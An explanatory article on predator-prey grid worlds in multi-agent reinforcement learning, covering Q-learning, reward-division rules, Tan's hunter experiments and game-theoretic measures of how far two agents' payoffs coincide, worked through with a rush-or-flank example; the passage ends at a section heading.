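# Predator-Prey Grid Worlds as a Test of Cooperation and Competition Between Learning Agents

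## The predator-prey grid world and why it is used

A predator-prey grid world is a small simulated board on which some agents, the predators, try to catch others, the prey, as they all move from cell to cell in discrete steps. The game is a standard exercise in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error while other programs act, and often learn, in the same environment. It can involve both cooperation and competition, because predators may gain from working together to capture prey that are trying to escape. How much of each a version involves depends mainly on what counts as a capture and who receives the reward for it.

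### One hunt on a 5×5 board

A simple example has two predators, A and B, and one prey on a board of 25 cells. Each of the three can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. POSGGym's *Predator Prey*, a ready-made version in Python, offers a board of this size and gives its predators the same five actions. The example also uses POSGGym's order of play, in which the prey moves first, and its limit of 50 steps. Two rules are simpler than POSGGym's: agents may share a cell, and a predator captures the prey by ending a step on the prey's cell.

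The prey starts in the middle of the board, with A at the left end of its row and B at the right end. In the first step, the prey stays where it is and each predator moves one cell towards it. In the second step, all three move up a row, so the predators are still on either side of the prey. In the third step, the prey stays where it is and A moves onto its cell, which counts as a capture and ends the game. If the prey had moved up or down instead, neither predator could have reached it in that step, and the chase would have continued until a capture or the fiftieth step.

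The whole run of play, from the starting positions to the capture or the time limit, is an episode. The predators are agents, meaning that each chooses its own actions. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes, such as moving left whenever the prey is to the left. Its reward is the number it receives at one step, perhaps 1 for a capture and a small negative number for every step without one. Its payoff is the total reward it can expect when every agent keeps to a fixed policy. Most studies discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so that the value of a situation s to an agent, when all agents follow the policies π, is

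V(π, s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the agent's rewards from that moment on and E is the average over chance events. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 for a capture in the third step is worth 0.81 at the start of the episode, and the same reward in the tenth step is worth 0.39. Discounting therefore favours quick hunts even when moving costs nothing.

A Markov game describes this kind of encounter mathematically. It specifies the agents, the possible states of the board, the actions available to each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward function for each agent. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and actions, not on how the agents got there. In the 5×5 game, a state consists of the three agents' positions. Agents may share cells, so there are 25 × 25 ×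 25 = 15,625 states.

An agent often cannot see the whole state, which is called partial observability. By default, a predator in POSGGym sees two cells in every direction. On a 5×5 board, it sees every cell from the center but only nine of the 25 from a corner, so a prey it cannot see could be in any of the other 16. These different states look the same to the predator, so it has to remember what it saw earlier or get the information from a partner.

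### Learning alone and learning jointly

Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to find a good policy by trial and error. The agent keeps a table with a number, Q(s, a), for every situation s and action a. The number is a running estimate of the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes that action and acts well afterwards. At first every entry is zero and the agent moves at random. After each step it corrects one entry:

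Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum runs over the actions b available there, and α (alpha) sets the size of the correction. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and no penalty for moving, the first time a predator steps right onto a prey, the entry for moving right when the prey is one cell to the right rises from 0 to 0.5. The next time the predator closes in from two cells away to one, the entry for that earlier move rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Over many episodes, the value of a capture spreads backwards to the moves that lead towards one. The agent mostly picks actions with high entries, but keeps some randomness so that it continues to try others.

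With two predators, A and B, the simplest arrangement is to give each its own table for its own five actions. Each is then an independent learner, which learns from its own experience and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning finds the best policy for a single agent in an environment with fixed rules and finitely many states. The proof does not apply to two learners, because B's behaviour is part of A's environment and changes as B learns. A move that A has found useless may be the right one a thousand episodes later. Independent learners often cope despite this, and *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Precup and Perkins, 2026) cites earlier comparisons in which they were competitive on several multi-agent tasks.

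A centralized learner estimates the value of the team's joint actions instead of each member's separate actions, so it can represent that moving up is good for A only if B moves up too. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of predators. Two predators with five actions each have 5² = 25 joint actions, and eight predators, the most that POSGGym allows, have 5⁸ = 390,625. On the fully visible 5×5 board with one prey, an independent predator needs a table of 15,625 × 5 = 78,125 entries, and a centralized learner for the pair needs five times as many. Each additional predator multiplies the states by 25 and the joint actions by 5, so the joint table grows 125-fold.

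Much current work takes a middle course called centralized training with decentralized execution. The agents may use joint information while they train, but afterwards each must act on its own observations. Value decomposition networks, a method of this kind, use neural networks in place of tables and treat the team's value as a sum with one term for each agent. Each agent can then pick the action that maximizes its own term, without a search through 390,625 combinations.

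### Who is paid for a capture

A team of predators needs a rule for who gets the reward. In the earlier example, A lands on the prey while B stands in the next cell. If a capture is worth 1, individual reward gives 1 to A and nothing to B, because only A made the capture. Split reward divides a fixed prize among the predators present, counted here as those on the prey's cell or next to it. Team reward gives every member of the team the same number, whoever made the capture.

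| Rule | A captures, B is next to the prey | A captures, B is in a far corner |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | A gets 1, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 0 |
| Split reward | A gets ½, B gets ½ | A gets 1, B gets 0 |
| Team reward | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Under individual reward, B gets nothing for blocking the prey's way, so it has a reason to do so only when that improves its own chances of a capture. Split reward gives B a share for being present, but A would receive twice as much by catching the prey alone. Team reward removes the conflict over who makes the capture but introduces the problem of credit assignment, which is working out how much each agent's action contributed to a reward given to the whole team. B receives the same reward of 1 whether it blocks an exit or idles in a corner, so it can learn the difference only over many episodes.

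Published versions vary these rules. In *Predatory-Prey Hex World*, a game on hexagonal cells, n predators that share a cell with m prey split the reward and receive m/n each. *Collaborative Predatory-Prey Hex World* uses a team reward, in which the predators receive 10 if at least one of them makes the capture. POSGGym lets the user choose between a team reward and one given only to the predators that took part. Under the second rule, each participant receives the full amount, so a helper does not reduce the others' reward.

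Under team reward, the predators share the same interests, which are opposed to the prey's. A payoff matrix, a table of each agent's payoff for every combination of choices, shows exactly how far two agents' interests coincide. The prey's interests are opposed to the predators' only if the prey has something to lose, as in *Predatory-Prey Hex World*, where a prey loses 100 each time a predator catches it. In many other versions, the prey follows a fixed rule and receives no reward, so these versions can test teamwork but not competition between learners.

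### From the pursuit problem to Tan's hunters

The game began as the pursuit problem, which Benda, Jagannathan and Dodhiawala set out in *On Optimal Cooperation of Knowledge Sources* (1986), a technical report from Boeing's computing arm. Stone and Veloso's 2000 survey of multi-agent systems describes the usual form, in which four predators try to surround one prey so that it has no free cell to move to. The prey moves at random and sometimes stays still, which makes it effectively slower than the predators.

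Several early studies compared hand-written rules. In 1990, Stephens and Merx sent each predator to the nearest of the four cells around the prey, so two predators sometimes headed for the same cell and blocked each other. In 1992, Korf used a rule that drew each predator towards the prey and pushed it away from the other predators. This spread them around the prey so well that Korf thought explicit cooperation was rarely necessary, in this game and perhaps elsewhere.

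Haynes and Sen then used simulated evolution to improve the prey too. On a board whose edges wrapped around, the evolved prey moved in a straight line, and neither Korf's predators nor predators evolved against it could catch it reliably. Korf's rule had worked because a randomly moving prey stays in one neighbourhood. Stone and Veloso had reservations about this result, since one predator could have stopped in the prey's path while the others closed in. They suspected that the evolutionary search had been poor or the predators too limited. In either case, a conclusion about how much cooperation predators need had depended on how the prey moved.

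In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) used Q-learning to train hunters to chase randomly moving prey on a square grid. A hunter could see prey only within a limited distance, and it observed only the relative position of the nearest one. Each move without a capture brought a small penalty, and the hunter or hunters involved in a capture received a reward. Tan measured performance by the average number of steps to the first capture. Independent learners needed far fewer steps than hunters that moved at random, and Tan asked whether cooperating learners would need fewer still. Cooperating hunters shared information but were not rewarded for captures in which they had no part.

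Tan first let hunters share what they saw. A scout that reported its sightings but could not catch anything shortened the hunt, and it helped more the further it could see. Two hunters that scouted for each other also outperformed independent hunters when both could see far. With the shortest sight, they did worse in training because a short-sighted partner could not stay with the prey long enough for the other hunter to learn to catch up.

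Some pairs of hunters shared what they had learned by using a single common policy, by averaging their policies every 10, 50 or 200 steps, or by passing each other complete records of successful hunts. In training runs of 500 trials, all of these pairs learned faster than independent pairs but ended up at the same level. Records from an expert hunter gave the quickest start.

In the most informative experiment, two hunters had to be on the prey's cell or next to it to catch it. With two prey on the board, independent hunters tended to head straight for whichever prey they saw, and failed whenever they chose different ones. Their results kept fluctuating. Hunters that could see their partner learned more slowly at first because they had many more situations to learn about, but they soon overtook the independent pair. Hunters that also exchanged sightings started even more slowly but performed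 best by the end of runs of 10,000 trials. The advantage remained with a single prey, when the hunters did not have to agree on a target. Tan interpreted this as a sign that the hunters had learned herding patterns, but did not analyze their movements.

The reward rule stayed the same within each comparison, so the gains came from information. Agents learned to hunt together once they could see each other, even though each was rewarded only for captures it took part in. These experiments did not test whether a team reward would have worked better or worse.

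### What the board offers researchers, and how much the versions differ

In *Aquarium*, Kölle, Erpelding and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier predator-prey simulations and found that researchers often use grids as a first test of cooperation methods because grids scale well, with one simulation handling up to a million agents. Small grids are also easy to inspect. *Predator–Prey Gridworld Environment* (Atif, 2025) presents a testbed in which a user can list every state and action, follow a run step by step and repeat it exactly. Atif and co-authors (2026) then studied predators and prey that use tabular learning. The main advantage for experiments on cooperation is probably that a researcher can change one rule and leave the rest alone. POSGGym, for example, has separate settings for how far agents see, how many predators are needed for a capture (from one to four) and who receives the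 reward.

Speed is harder to vary on a grid, so researchers usually slow the prey by making it stay still some of the time. Sharma and colleagues use prey that stay put with probability 0.3 and otherwise move in one of the four directions, each with probability 0.175. Kölle and colleagues gave up the grid for a similar reason. Swarming depends on fine steering that cells are too coarse to show, so their *Aquarium* is a continuous arena where speed, viewing distance and angle of view can be set separately for predators and prey. Stone and Veloso liked the pursuit problem but called it a toy domain.

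Researchers still use the predator-prey grid world. In February 2026 Sharma and colleagues used it to study agents that can create further agents. Two predators start on a 21×21 board with 42 prey and may add others, up to a total of ten, with a penalty for each addition. The study compared giving every living predator a reward of 5 for each capture with dividing the 5 equally among them, including those not near the prey. With the divided reward, methods that maximise each agent's own return tended not to add predators, while value decomposition networks settled on about six. With the full reward, the best policy was to add as many as the rules allowed, even when the penalty was five times as large, but independent Q-learning failed to find it. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, May 2026)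 replaced numerical rewards with preferences between pairs of short runs, and tested the method in a predator-prey environment and a separate grid world.

Two older studies of communication between agents show how much the rules can differ between versions of the environment. In *Learning to Ground Decentralized Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2022), predators cannot see each other and lose 0.5 for a failed capture attempt. In *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018), the prey never moves, and each predator that finds it stays there and keeps collecting reward. That study also has a competitive setting in which a predator earns less when others reach the prey, so the predators compete with each other.

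| Version | Board | What a capture takes | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan, joint task | Square grid, one or two prey | Two hunters on or beside the prey's cell | The hunters involved |
| *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* | Three sizes, one of them 10×10 with five predators | Reaching a stationary prey | Each predator that arrives; the amount rises, falls or stays level as others arrive |
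| *Learning to Ground Decentralized Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* | 7×7 | Leaving the prey no cell to move to | The whole team, 10 |
| POSGGym, default settings | 10×10, two predators, three prey | Both predators next to the prey | The whole team, ⅓ each per prey |
| Sharma and colleagues | 21×21, two to ten predators, 42 prey | Two predators within range | All living predators, in full or divided |

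These differences determine what a capture shows about cooperation. If the predators must surround the prey, every capture requires at least two of them in the right places, because even a corner cell has two exits. If one predator can catch the prey by landing on it, a team can make many captures without its members taking notice of each other. Capture counts from these two kinds of game are therefore not comparable, and a high count in the kind that allows solo captures is weak evidence of teamwork.

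## How payoff matrices show whether two agents' rewards coincide

A payoff matrix sets two agents' payoffs side by side, showing whether the outcomes that are good for one are also good for the other. Game theorists usually draw these matrices for a single decision, but a hunt on a grid lasts many steps. Each choice in a matrix for a hunt therefore has to stand for a whole policy, which a predator follows throughout the episode.

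Suppose that predators A and B chase one prey whose policy never changes. Each predator can either rush (head straight for the prey) or flank (go round to cut off its escape). A capture is worth 10, and under individual reward the predator that makes it gets all 10. A researcher would fill in the payoff matrix by running many episodes with each pairing of policies and averaging the rewards.

In this made-up hunt, two rushers get in each other's way and catch the prey in only 40% of episodes. Each of them makes half of the captures, so each has a payoff of 0.2 × 10 = 2. A rusher and a flanker together catch the prey in 90% of episodes. The rusher makes the capture in 80% of episodes and the flanker in 10%, for payoffs of 8 and 1. Two flankers put too little pressure on the prey and catch it in 10% of episodes, which is worth 0.5 to each. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

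| | B rushes | B flanks |
|---|---|---|
| A rushes | 2, 2 | 8, 1 |
| A flanks | 1, 8 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Rushing dominates flanking, meaning that it gives a predator a higher payoff whatever its partner does. A predator gets 2 for rushing and 1 for flanking if its partner rushes, and 8 for rushing and 0.5 for flanking if its partner flanks. Two predators that each maximize their own payoff will therefore both rush, and will catch the prey less than half as often as they could. Both rushing is also the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. No single cell is better for both predators than (2, 2), but both would do better by taking turns at flanking, since each would then average 4.5.

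All of these numbers depend on the prey, and a prey that moved differently would produce a different table.

### Common, opposed and mixed interests

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so with two players, one gains what the other loses. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, define both for any number of players, call the first "common interest games", and treat the two as the basic models of cooperation and competition.

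In a simple zero-sum contest, a prey runs for the left or right exit and a predator guards one of them. If they pick the same exit, the predator gains 1 and the prey loses 1. If they pick different exits, the payoffs are reversed. Whatever they pick, one of them would have done better to pick the other exit, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, each picks either exit with equal probability.

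*"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* notes that people often use "zero-sum" more loosely, to mean that the payoffs add up to the same number in every outcome. If two predators were certain to catch the prey and differed only over who made the capture, their payoffs would always add up to 10. Subtracting 5 from every payoff would make the game zero-sum without changing either predator's best choice. Payoffs on different scales can also hide a conflict. In *Predatory-Prey Hex World*, a predator that catches a prey alone gains 1 and the prey loses 100, so their payoffs add up to −99. If captures were the only source of reward, the predator's and prey's interests would still be exactly opposed, and dividing the prey's payoffs by 100 would make the game zero-sum.

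Rush-or-flank is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Both predators prefer two rushers to two flankers, but when they take different roles, each wants to be the rusher.

### The common part and the conflict part

Any two-player game is the sum of a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game. Let A and B now also stand for the tables of the two predators' payoffs. The common part C is the average of the two tables, and the conflict part Z is half the difference:

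C = (A + B)/2 and Z = (A − B)/2, so that A = C + Z and B = C − Z

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, present this split and note that it is unique. Adding the last two equations gives A + B = 2C and subtracting them gives A − B = 2Z, so A and B determine C and Z.

| Policies of A and B | A's payoff | B's payoff | Common part C | Conflict part Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
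| Rush, rush | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rush, flank | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Flank, rush | 1 | 8 | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| Flank, flank | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under C alone, the predators do best when one rushes and the other flanks, regardless of which one rushes. Z gives each predator a reason to rush, because a predator that rushes while its partner flanks takes 3.5 from its partner. With individual rewards, a predator responds to the sum of C and Z, and in this game the incentive from Z is stronger.

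Kalai and Kalai's example has much the same structure. Two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there, earning $300 and $100. Together they would earn $680 if the second vendor went to the airport instead. To find a fair agreement, Kalai and Kalai take the best outcome of the common part, worth $340 to each, and add what each player can secure in the conflict part, which is $100 for the first vendor and −$100 for the second. The result is $440 and $240, which the vendors can reach if the second works at the airport and the first pays the second $160.

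The same calculation for the predators gives 4.5 each, because neither has an advantage in the conflict part. A rusher with 8 would transfer 3.5 to a flanker with 1. This solution requires players to make binding agreements and transfer rewards, and predators in a grid world usually can't do either. The researcher can produce a similar effect by changing the reward rule for who receives the 10.

The split also works for larger teams, as *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010) notes. The common part is the team's average payoff, and each agent's conflict part is its own payoff minus that average. If three predators have payoffs of 6, 3 and 0 in some cell, the common part is 3 for all of them and the conflict parts are 3, 0 and −3.

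### What a team reward removes

Under a team reward, both predators receive 10 for every capture. Each predator's payoff becomes A + B, which is 2C. The conflict part disappears, because two equal payoffs have a difference of zero:

| | B rushes | B flanks |
|---|---|---|
| A rushes | 4, 4 | 9, 9 |
| A flanks | 9, 9 | 1, 1 |

Giving each predator 5 for every capture would produce C itself. Doubling all payoffs does not change which policies are best, so the two rules are equivalent here. They are not equivalent if the agents also receive penalties that are not doubled, such as the penalty for each added predator in Sharma and colleagues' study.

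When the predators share the reward, rushing no longer dominates. A predator should now flank if the other rushes, for a reward of 9 instead of 4, and rush if the other flanks, for 9 instead of 1. These two best outcomes are both Nash equilibria, and the table doesn't show which predator should flank, so the predators now have a coordination problem instead of a conflict. If each expects the other to rush, both flank and the reward falls to 1.

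That problem can be costly. Suppose that both predators run the same policy, as some of Tan's pairs did, and see nothing that distinguishes one from the other. Each then rushes with the same probability p, and their expected payoff is

4p² + 18p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 16p − 13p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 8/13, where it is about 5.9. Although the agents have no conflict of interest, they lose roughly a third of the available 9 because they have no way to assign the roles. A signal, a difference in starting position or a fixed convention would solve the problem. Learners may also face relative overgeneralization, in which a partner's random exploration makes an agent's part in the best joint action look bad.

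Hwang and Rey-Bellet also divide games more finely, which helps to explain why the predators' best choices change. Under individual reward, rushing yields 1 more than flanking if the partner rushes and 7.5 more if it flanks, which is an average advantage of 4.25, plus or minus 3.25 depending on the partner. In their decomposition, the average belongs to a component in which each player's payoff depends only on its own choice, and the variation belongs to a common-payoff component that favours taking different roles. The average is larger than the variation, so rushing is always the better choice. Under team reward, rushing yields 5 less than flanking if the partner rushes and 8 more if it flanks, which is an average advantage of 1.5, plus or minus 6.5. The variation is now larger than the average, so each predator does best by taking the role its partner doesn't.

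A different decomposition, from *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010), separates any game into three components. The potential component has the same incentives as a common-payoff game, the harmonic component represents conflict, and the nonstrategic component consists of payoffs that a player's own choice cannot affect. The individual-reward version of rush-or-flank has no harmonic component, which looks paradoxical at first. Each predator has the same incentives as in a common-payoff game that gives both of them 8.5 if both rush, 7.5 if one rushes and 0 if neither does. Adding 0.5 to a predator's payoff when its partner flanks and subtracting 6.5 when its partner rushes restores the original payoffs.

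The harm that a rusher does to its partner is thus part of the partner's nonstrategic component. The partner can do nothing about it, and the rusher has no reason to take it into account. Candogan and colleagues show that this component never changes which outcomes are equilibria, though it does affect how good the equilibria are for the players. A team reward changes the equilibria because it adds the harm to the rusher's own payoff. Candogan and colleagues' harmonic component identifies games like the contest over the two exits, where one player always wants to change its choice. Kalai and Kalai's conflict part instead measures any difference between the players' payoffs, including differences that affect neither player's incentives.

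### Correlation between payoffs

The simplest single measure of how far two agents' interests coincide is the correlation between their payoffs. *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games* (Zizzo, 2004) uses it as a measure of "game harmony". It runs from −1 for zero-sum games to +1 for games in which the players' payoffs rise and fall together. In rush-or-flank with individual rewards, each predator's average payoff over the four cells is 2.875. Multiplying A's deviation from the average by B's in each cell and adding up the products gives −12.81. The squared deviations of either predator add up to 36.19, so the correlation is −12.81/36.19, or about −0.35, compared with +1 under team reward.

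Theorists also use the correlation between two players' payoffs to generate games with a chosen degree of conflict. In *Statistical mechanics of random two-player games*, Berg draws large payoff matrices at random and sets the correlation with a single parameter, which varies continuously from −1 (zero-sum games) through 0 (unrelated payoffs) to +1 (identical payoffs).

The correlation between players' payoffs predicts human behaviour fairly well. Zizzo reports earlier experiments in which game harmony and the rate of cooperation correlated at between 0.56 and 0.96, depending on the set of games and the definition of cooperation. The relationship was stronger for well-known games than for randomly generated ones. In *Game harmony* (Zizzo and Tan, 2011), the measure again helped predict behaviour in both sorts of game, without information about the players' rationality, beliefs or social preferences.

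The measure's weakness is that it gives every cell of the table the same weight, including cells the players would never choose. Zizzo acknowledges that it is sensitive to duplicated strategies. If the table lists flanking on the left and flanking on the right as separate policies with the same payoffs, the correlation in rush-or-flank moves from −0.35 to −0.21. Merging equivalent strategies solves this, but not the more general problem. Suppose each predator could also abandon the hunt, which would end the episode with a penalty of 10 for both. Neither would ever want to, and both would still rush, but the correlation would jump to +0.88 because the five new cells are equally bad for both predators.

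A grid game has too many policies to list. Even on the fully visible 5×5 board, with 15,625 states, a single predator has 5^15,625 deterministic policies, a number with more than 10,000 digits. Any payoff matrix for such a game covers only a handful of policies that a researcher has picked or trained, so the correlation between the agents' rewards partly reflects that selection.

### The size of the conflict part, and the problem of units

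In *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022) base an index on the split into common and conflict parts. They subtract each player's average payoff, square what remains and calculate the conflict part's share of the total. The index is 0 when interests coincide and 1 when they are opposed. For rush-or-flank, it is 49/72.4, or about 0.68, under individual reward and 0 under team reward. When both players' payoffs vary equally, as they do here, the index equals (1 − r)/2, where r is the correlation between them.

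The index can distinguish between games that have the same Kalai and Kalai solution. Demuynck and colleagues construct three games in which that solution gives the players payoffs of 95 and 145. In one, the second player always receives exactly 50 more than the first, so they agree about which outcomes are better and the index is 0. In another, the players have almost nothing in common and the index is about 0.997. Side payments could produce the same result in both games, but without them only the players in the first could easily agree on an outcome. Some experimental evidence also supports the index. In two versions of a contest in which people spent resources fighting over a prize, the index was 0.24 and 0.43, and contestants fought more in the version with the higher value.

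Both the split and the index require the players' payoffs to be in comparable units. Suppose B's rewards in rush-or-flank are doubled, perhaps because its programmer chose a different scale. B's incentives stay the same, and rushing still dominates for both predators. But the common part is now 8.5 when B rushes and A flanks, and 5 when they swap roles, so there appears to be one best outcome instead of two. The index falls slightly to 0.64, while the correlation stays at −0.35.

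The vendor game has the same problem. Demuynck and colleagues use a version in which the first vendor's payoffs are a sixth of those in Kalai and Kalai. In the best outcome of the common part, the first vendor is then at the airport instead of the second vendor, and the advantage in the conflict part passes from the first vendor to the second. Kalai and Kalai avoid this problem by assuming that the players measure payoffs in money and value it equally. Predators on one team can meet a similar condition, since each can count its rewards in captures. A predator and a prey have no obvious common unit, so the size of their common part means little.

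### How much of its own reward an agent can keep

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) measure conflict by how much reward the agents would have to exchange to overcome it. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. If rᵢ is agent i's original reward, its reward after the exchange is

rᵢ′ = s rᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] × (the sum of the other agents' rewards)

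The symmetrical self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of its own reward that every agent can keep, with the rest going to the others, while cooperation remains the best choice whatever the others do. It applies to social dilemmas, in which cooperating always benefits the group but can cost the individual. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting and gives its partner 3 by cooperating. If both players keep a share s of their rewards, a player receives 3(1 − s) from cooperating and s from defecting. Cooperating is better when 3(1 − s) is greater than s, so s* is 3/4. A lower s* indicates a harder dilemma, because the agents have to give away more. When each of n agents keeps 1/n, all receive an equal share of the total and do best by maximizing it, as they would with a team reward.

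Sharing rewards with every other agent may be wasteful, so Willis and colleagues also define a general self-interest level, which lets agents give different shares to different partners. In a three-player dilemma where each player's cooperation helps both others, the players can keep at most 3/5 of their rewards. If each player's cooperation helps only one other, they can keep 3/4, as long as each gives the remaining quarter to the player whose choice affects them. This could matter on large boards, where a predator's movements may affect only its neighbours.

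Rush-or-flank has no self-interest level in this sense, because flanking is not always good for the team. A second flanker reduces the total payoff from 9 to 1, and no exchange can make flanking the best choice beside another flanker. Beside a rusher, a predator receives s × 1 + (1 − s) × 8 = 8 − 7s after the exchange if it flanks and 2 if it rushes. Flanking is then the better choice if the predator keeps less than 6/7 of its own reward.

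After an exchange, A's payoff is C + (2s − 1)Z. The common part, C, stays the same, while the conflict part shrinks and disappears at s = ½. At s = 0.8, two rushers get 2 each, while a rusher paired with a flanker gets 6.6 and the flanker gets 2.4. Taking different roles is therefore an equilibrium, but both predators would much rather be the rusher. When s is between ½ and 6/7, the predators face both a coordination problem and a conflict over roles. Giving away a little over a seventh of their rewards is enough to make flanking worthwhile, but only equal sharing removes the conflict.

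This threshold also depends on the units of reward. If B's rewards were twice as large, A would flank when B rushes if A kept less than 12/13 of its own reward, but B would flank when A rushes only if B kept less than 3/4 of its own. Willis and colleagues therefore assume a common currency that all players value equally.

### How well one agent's choice serves the other

All of these numbers describe the reward structure. In 2021, during an online discussion about how to quantify the alignment between two players, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure of what a player actually does. It takes A's choice as given and asks how good B's choice is for A compared with the alternatives that B had:

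alignment of B with A = (A's payoff − the lowest B could have given it) / (the highest B could have given it − the lowest)

If A rushes, it gets 2 if B also rushes and 8 if B flanks. B therefore scores 0 for rushing, 1 for flanking and 0.5 for doing each half of the time. If A flanks, it gets 1 if B rushes and 0.5 if B also flanks, so B scores 1 for rushing. The same holds for A's choices. Both predators score 1 when they take different roles and 0 when they take the same role. A rusher with a payoff of 8 scores 1 even though its partner gets only 1, because the partner would have got 0.5 if both had flanked.

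A team reward leaves these scores unchanged. Two predators that both rush under a team reward score 0 even though their payoffs are identical, and in the contest over the two exits, a prey that ran into the guarded exit would score 1 even though its interests are opposed to the predator's. Kosoy's measure describes behaviour in a game, and the game itself sets only the range of possible scores. The two players can also have different scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who cooperates with a defector scores 1 while the defector scores 0. Correlation cannot show this difference because it produces one number for the pair.

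The measure describes B's incentives if B is assumed to choose the action with the highest payoff for itself. If A rushes, B then scores 0 under individual reward and 1 under team reward. If A flanks, B rushes and scores 1 under both rules, so the result still depends on what A does. The measure is also undefined when B's choice makes no difference to A. Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether to count such cases as full alignment.

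| Measure | Individual reward | Team reward | Individual reward, B's doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff correlation | −0.35 | +1 | −0.35 |
| Index of Demuynck and colleagues | 0.68 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Share below which flanking beside a rusher pays | 6/7 for both | Any share | 12/13 for A, 3/4 for B |
| Kosoy's measure, both rush | 0 for both | 0 for both | 0 for both |
| Kosoy's measure, one rushes and one flanks | 1 for both | 1 for both | 1 for both |

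### Whether the matrix alone fixes alignment

Participants in the 2021 discussion also disagreed about whether the payoff matrix is enough to answer a question about alignment. Some argued that it is, because payoffs in standard game theory are utilities, which already reflect everything a player wants. A player that wants to help its partner has different payoffs from one that does not, and so belongs in a different matrix. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* makes the related point that the usual assumptions about rational players hold only if the payoffs are utilities and not resources such as money or power. On this view, if a predator willingly flanks beside a rusher for 1 instead of 2, the table does not show its actual payoffs.

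Others replied that a game consists of players, available choices and payoffs, and that nothing in this definition requires the players to choose well. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, and either can catch a hare alone. A hunter's partner may go after the stag or a hare, even though the stag would be better for both. The matrix is the same either way, but a partner who goes after the stag is more helpful. The other side answered that an agent can make mistakes, but if it consistently chose lower payoffs over higher ones, it would be hard to say in what sense they were its payoffs.

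Much of the disagreement is about what the numbers represent. In a predator-prey grid world, they are rewards that a researcher chose to train the agents, and the resulting policies often fail to maximize them, as when Tan's independent hunters went after different prey. The second view therefore seems to fit trained agents better. The matrix shows which behaviour the training rewards, but finding out what the agents have learned requires separate measurements. If training did produce a policy that was optimal against its partner, the matrix would be a much better guide to behaviour, although in the team version of rush-or-flank it would still not show which agent flanks.

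### Why identical payoffs hide motives

Under a team reward, even perfect training leaves open how much a predator cares about its partner's payoff. Zizzo represents concern for another player by adding a fraction of that player's payoff to one's own, so a predator with concern w maximizes its own payoff plus w times its partner's. The value of w is 0 for a purely selfish predator, 1 for one that gives both payoffs equal weight, and negative for a spiteful one. "Caring" here means only that an agent's choices maximize such a sum.

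Under a team reward, both predators receive the same payoff T, so a predator's own payoff plus w times its partner's is T + wT = (1 + w)T. For any w above −1, this is a positive multiple of T, so the same policies maximize both. When its partner rushes, a selfish predator (w = 0) values flanking at 9 and rushing at 4. With w = 1, the values are 18 and 8, and for a spiteful predator with w = −0.5, they are 4.5 and 2. All three predators flank and produce the same capture rate.

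Individual rewards can separate a predator that values its partner's reward from a selfish or spiteful one. If a predator flanks while its partner rushes, it gets 1 and its partner gets 8. If both rush, each gets 2. Selfish and spiteful predators therefore rush. A predator that gives its partner's reward a weight of w relative to its own flanks only if 1 + 8w is greater than 2 + 2w, so w must be more than 1/6. If predators instead trade shares of their rewards, a predator that keeps 6/7 of its own and receives 1/7 of its partner's has a w of exactly 1/6, so it must keep less than 6/7 to prefer flanking.

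A team that catches the prey in 90% of episodes under a team reward has therefore learned to take complementary roles, which can be difficult. Its score does not show whether either predator would flank if only the rusher were rewarded. Testing that requires a situation in which helping lowers the helper's immediate reward, and even then a single helpful choice could be a mistake or a way to gain more reward later. A selfish predator that hunts with the same partner many times may flank now so that the partner will flank in a later hunt, because taking turns brings it 4.5 per hunt and constant rushing brings it 2. Varying how much reward the helper gives up and removing the prospect of future hunts would make these explanations easier to tell apart.

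## Experiments that change how the capture reward is divided

A payoff matrix shows which behaviour a reward rule favours, but not whether agents will learn it. Researchers can test this by training predators for the same hunt under different rules, and the results have been mixed. Team reward helped a pair of predators divide the roles of chasing and blocking, while individual reward worked better for a large team that had to spread out and search.

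### Shared and individual reward in a continuous arena

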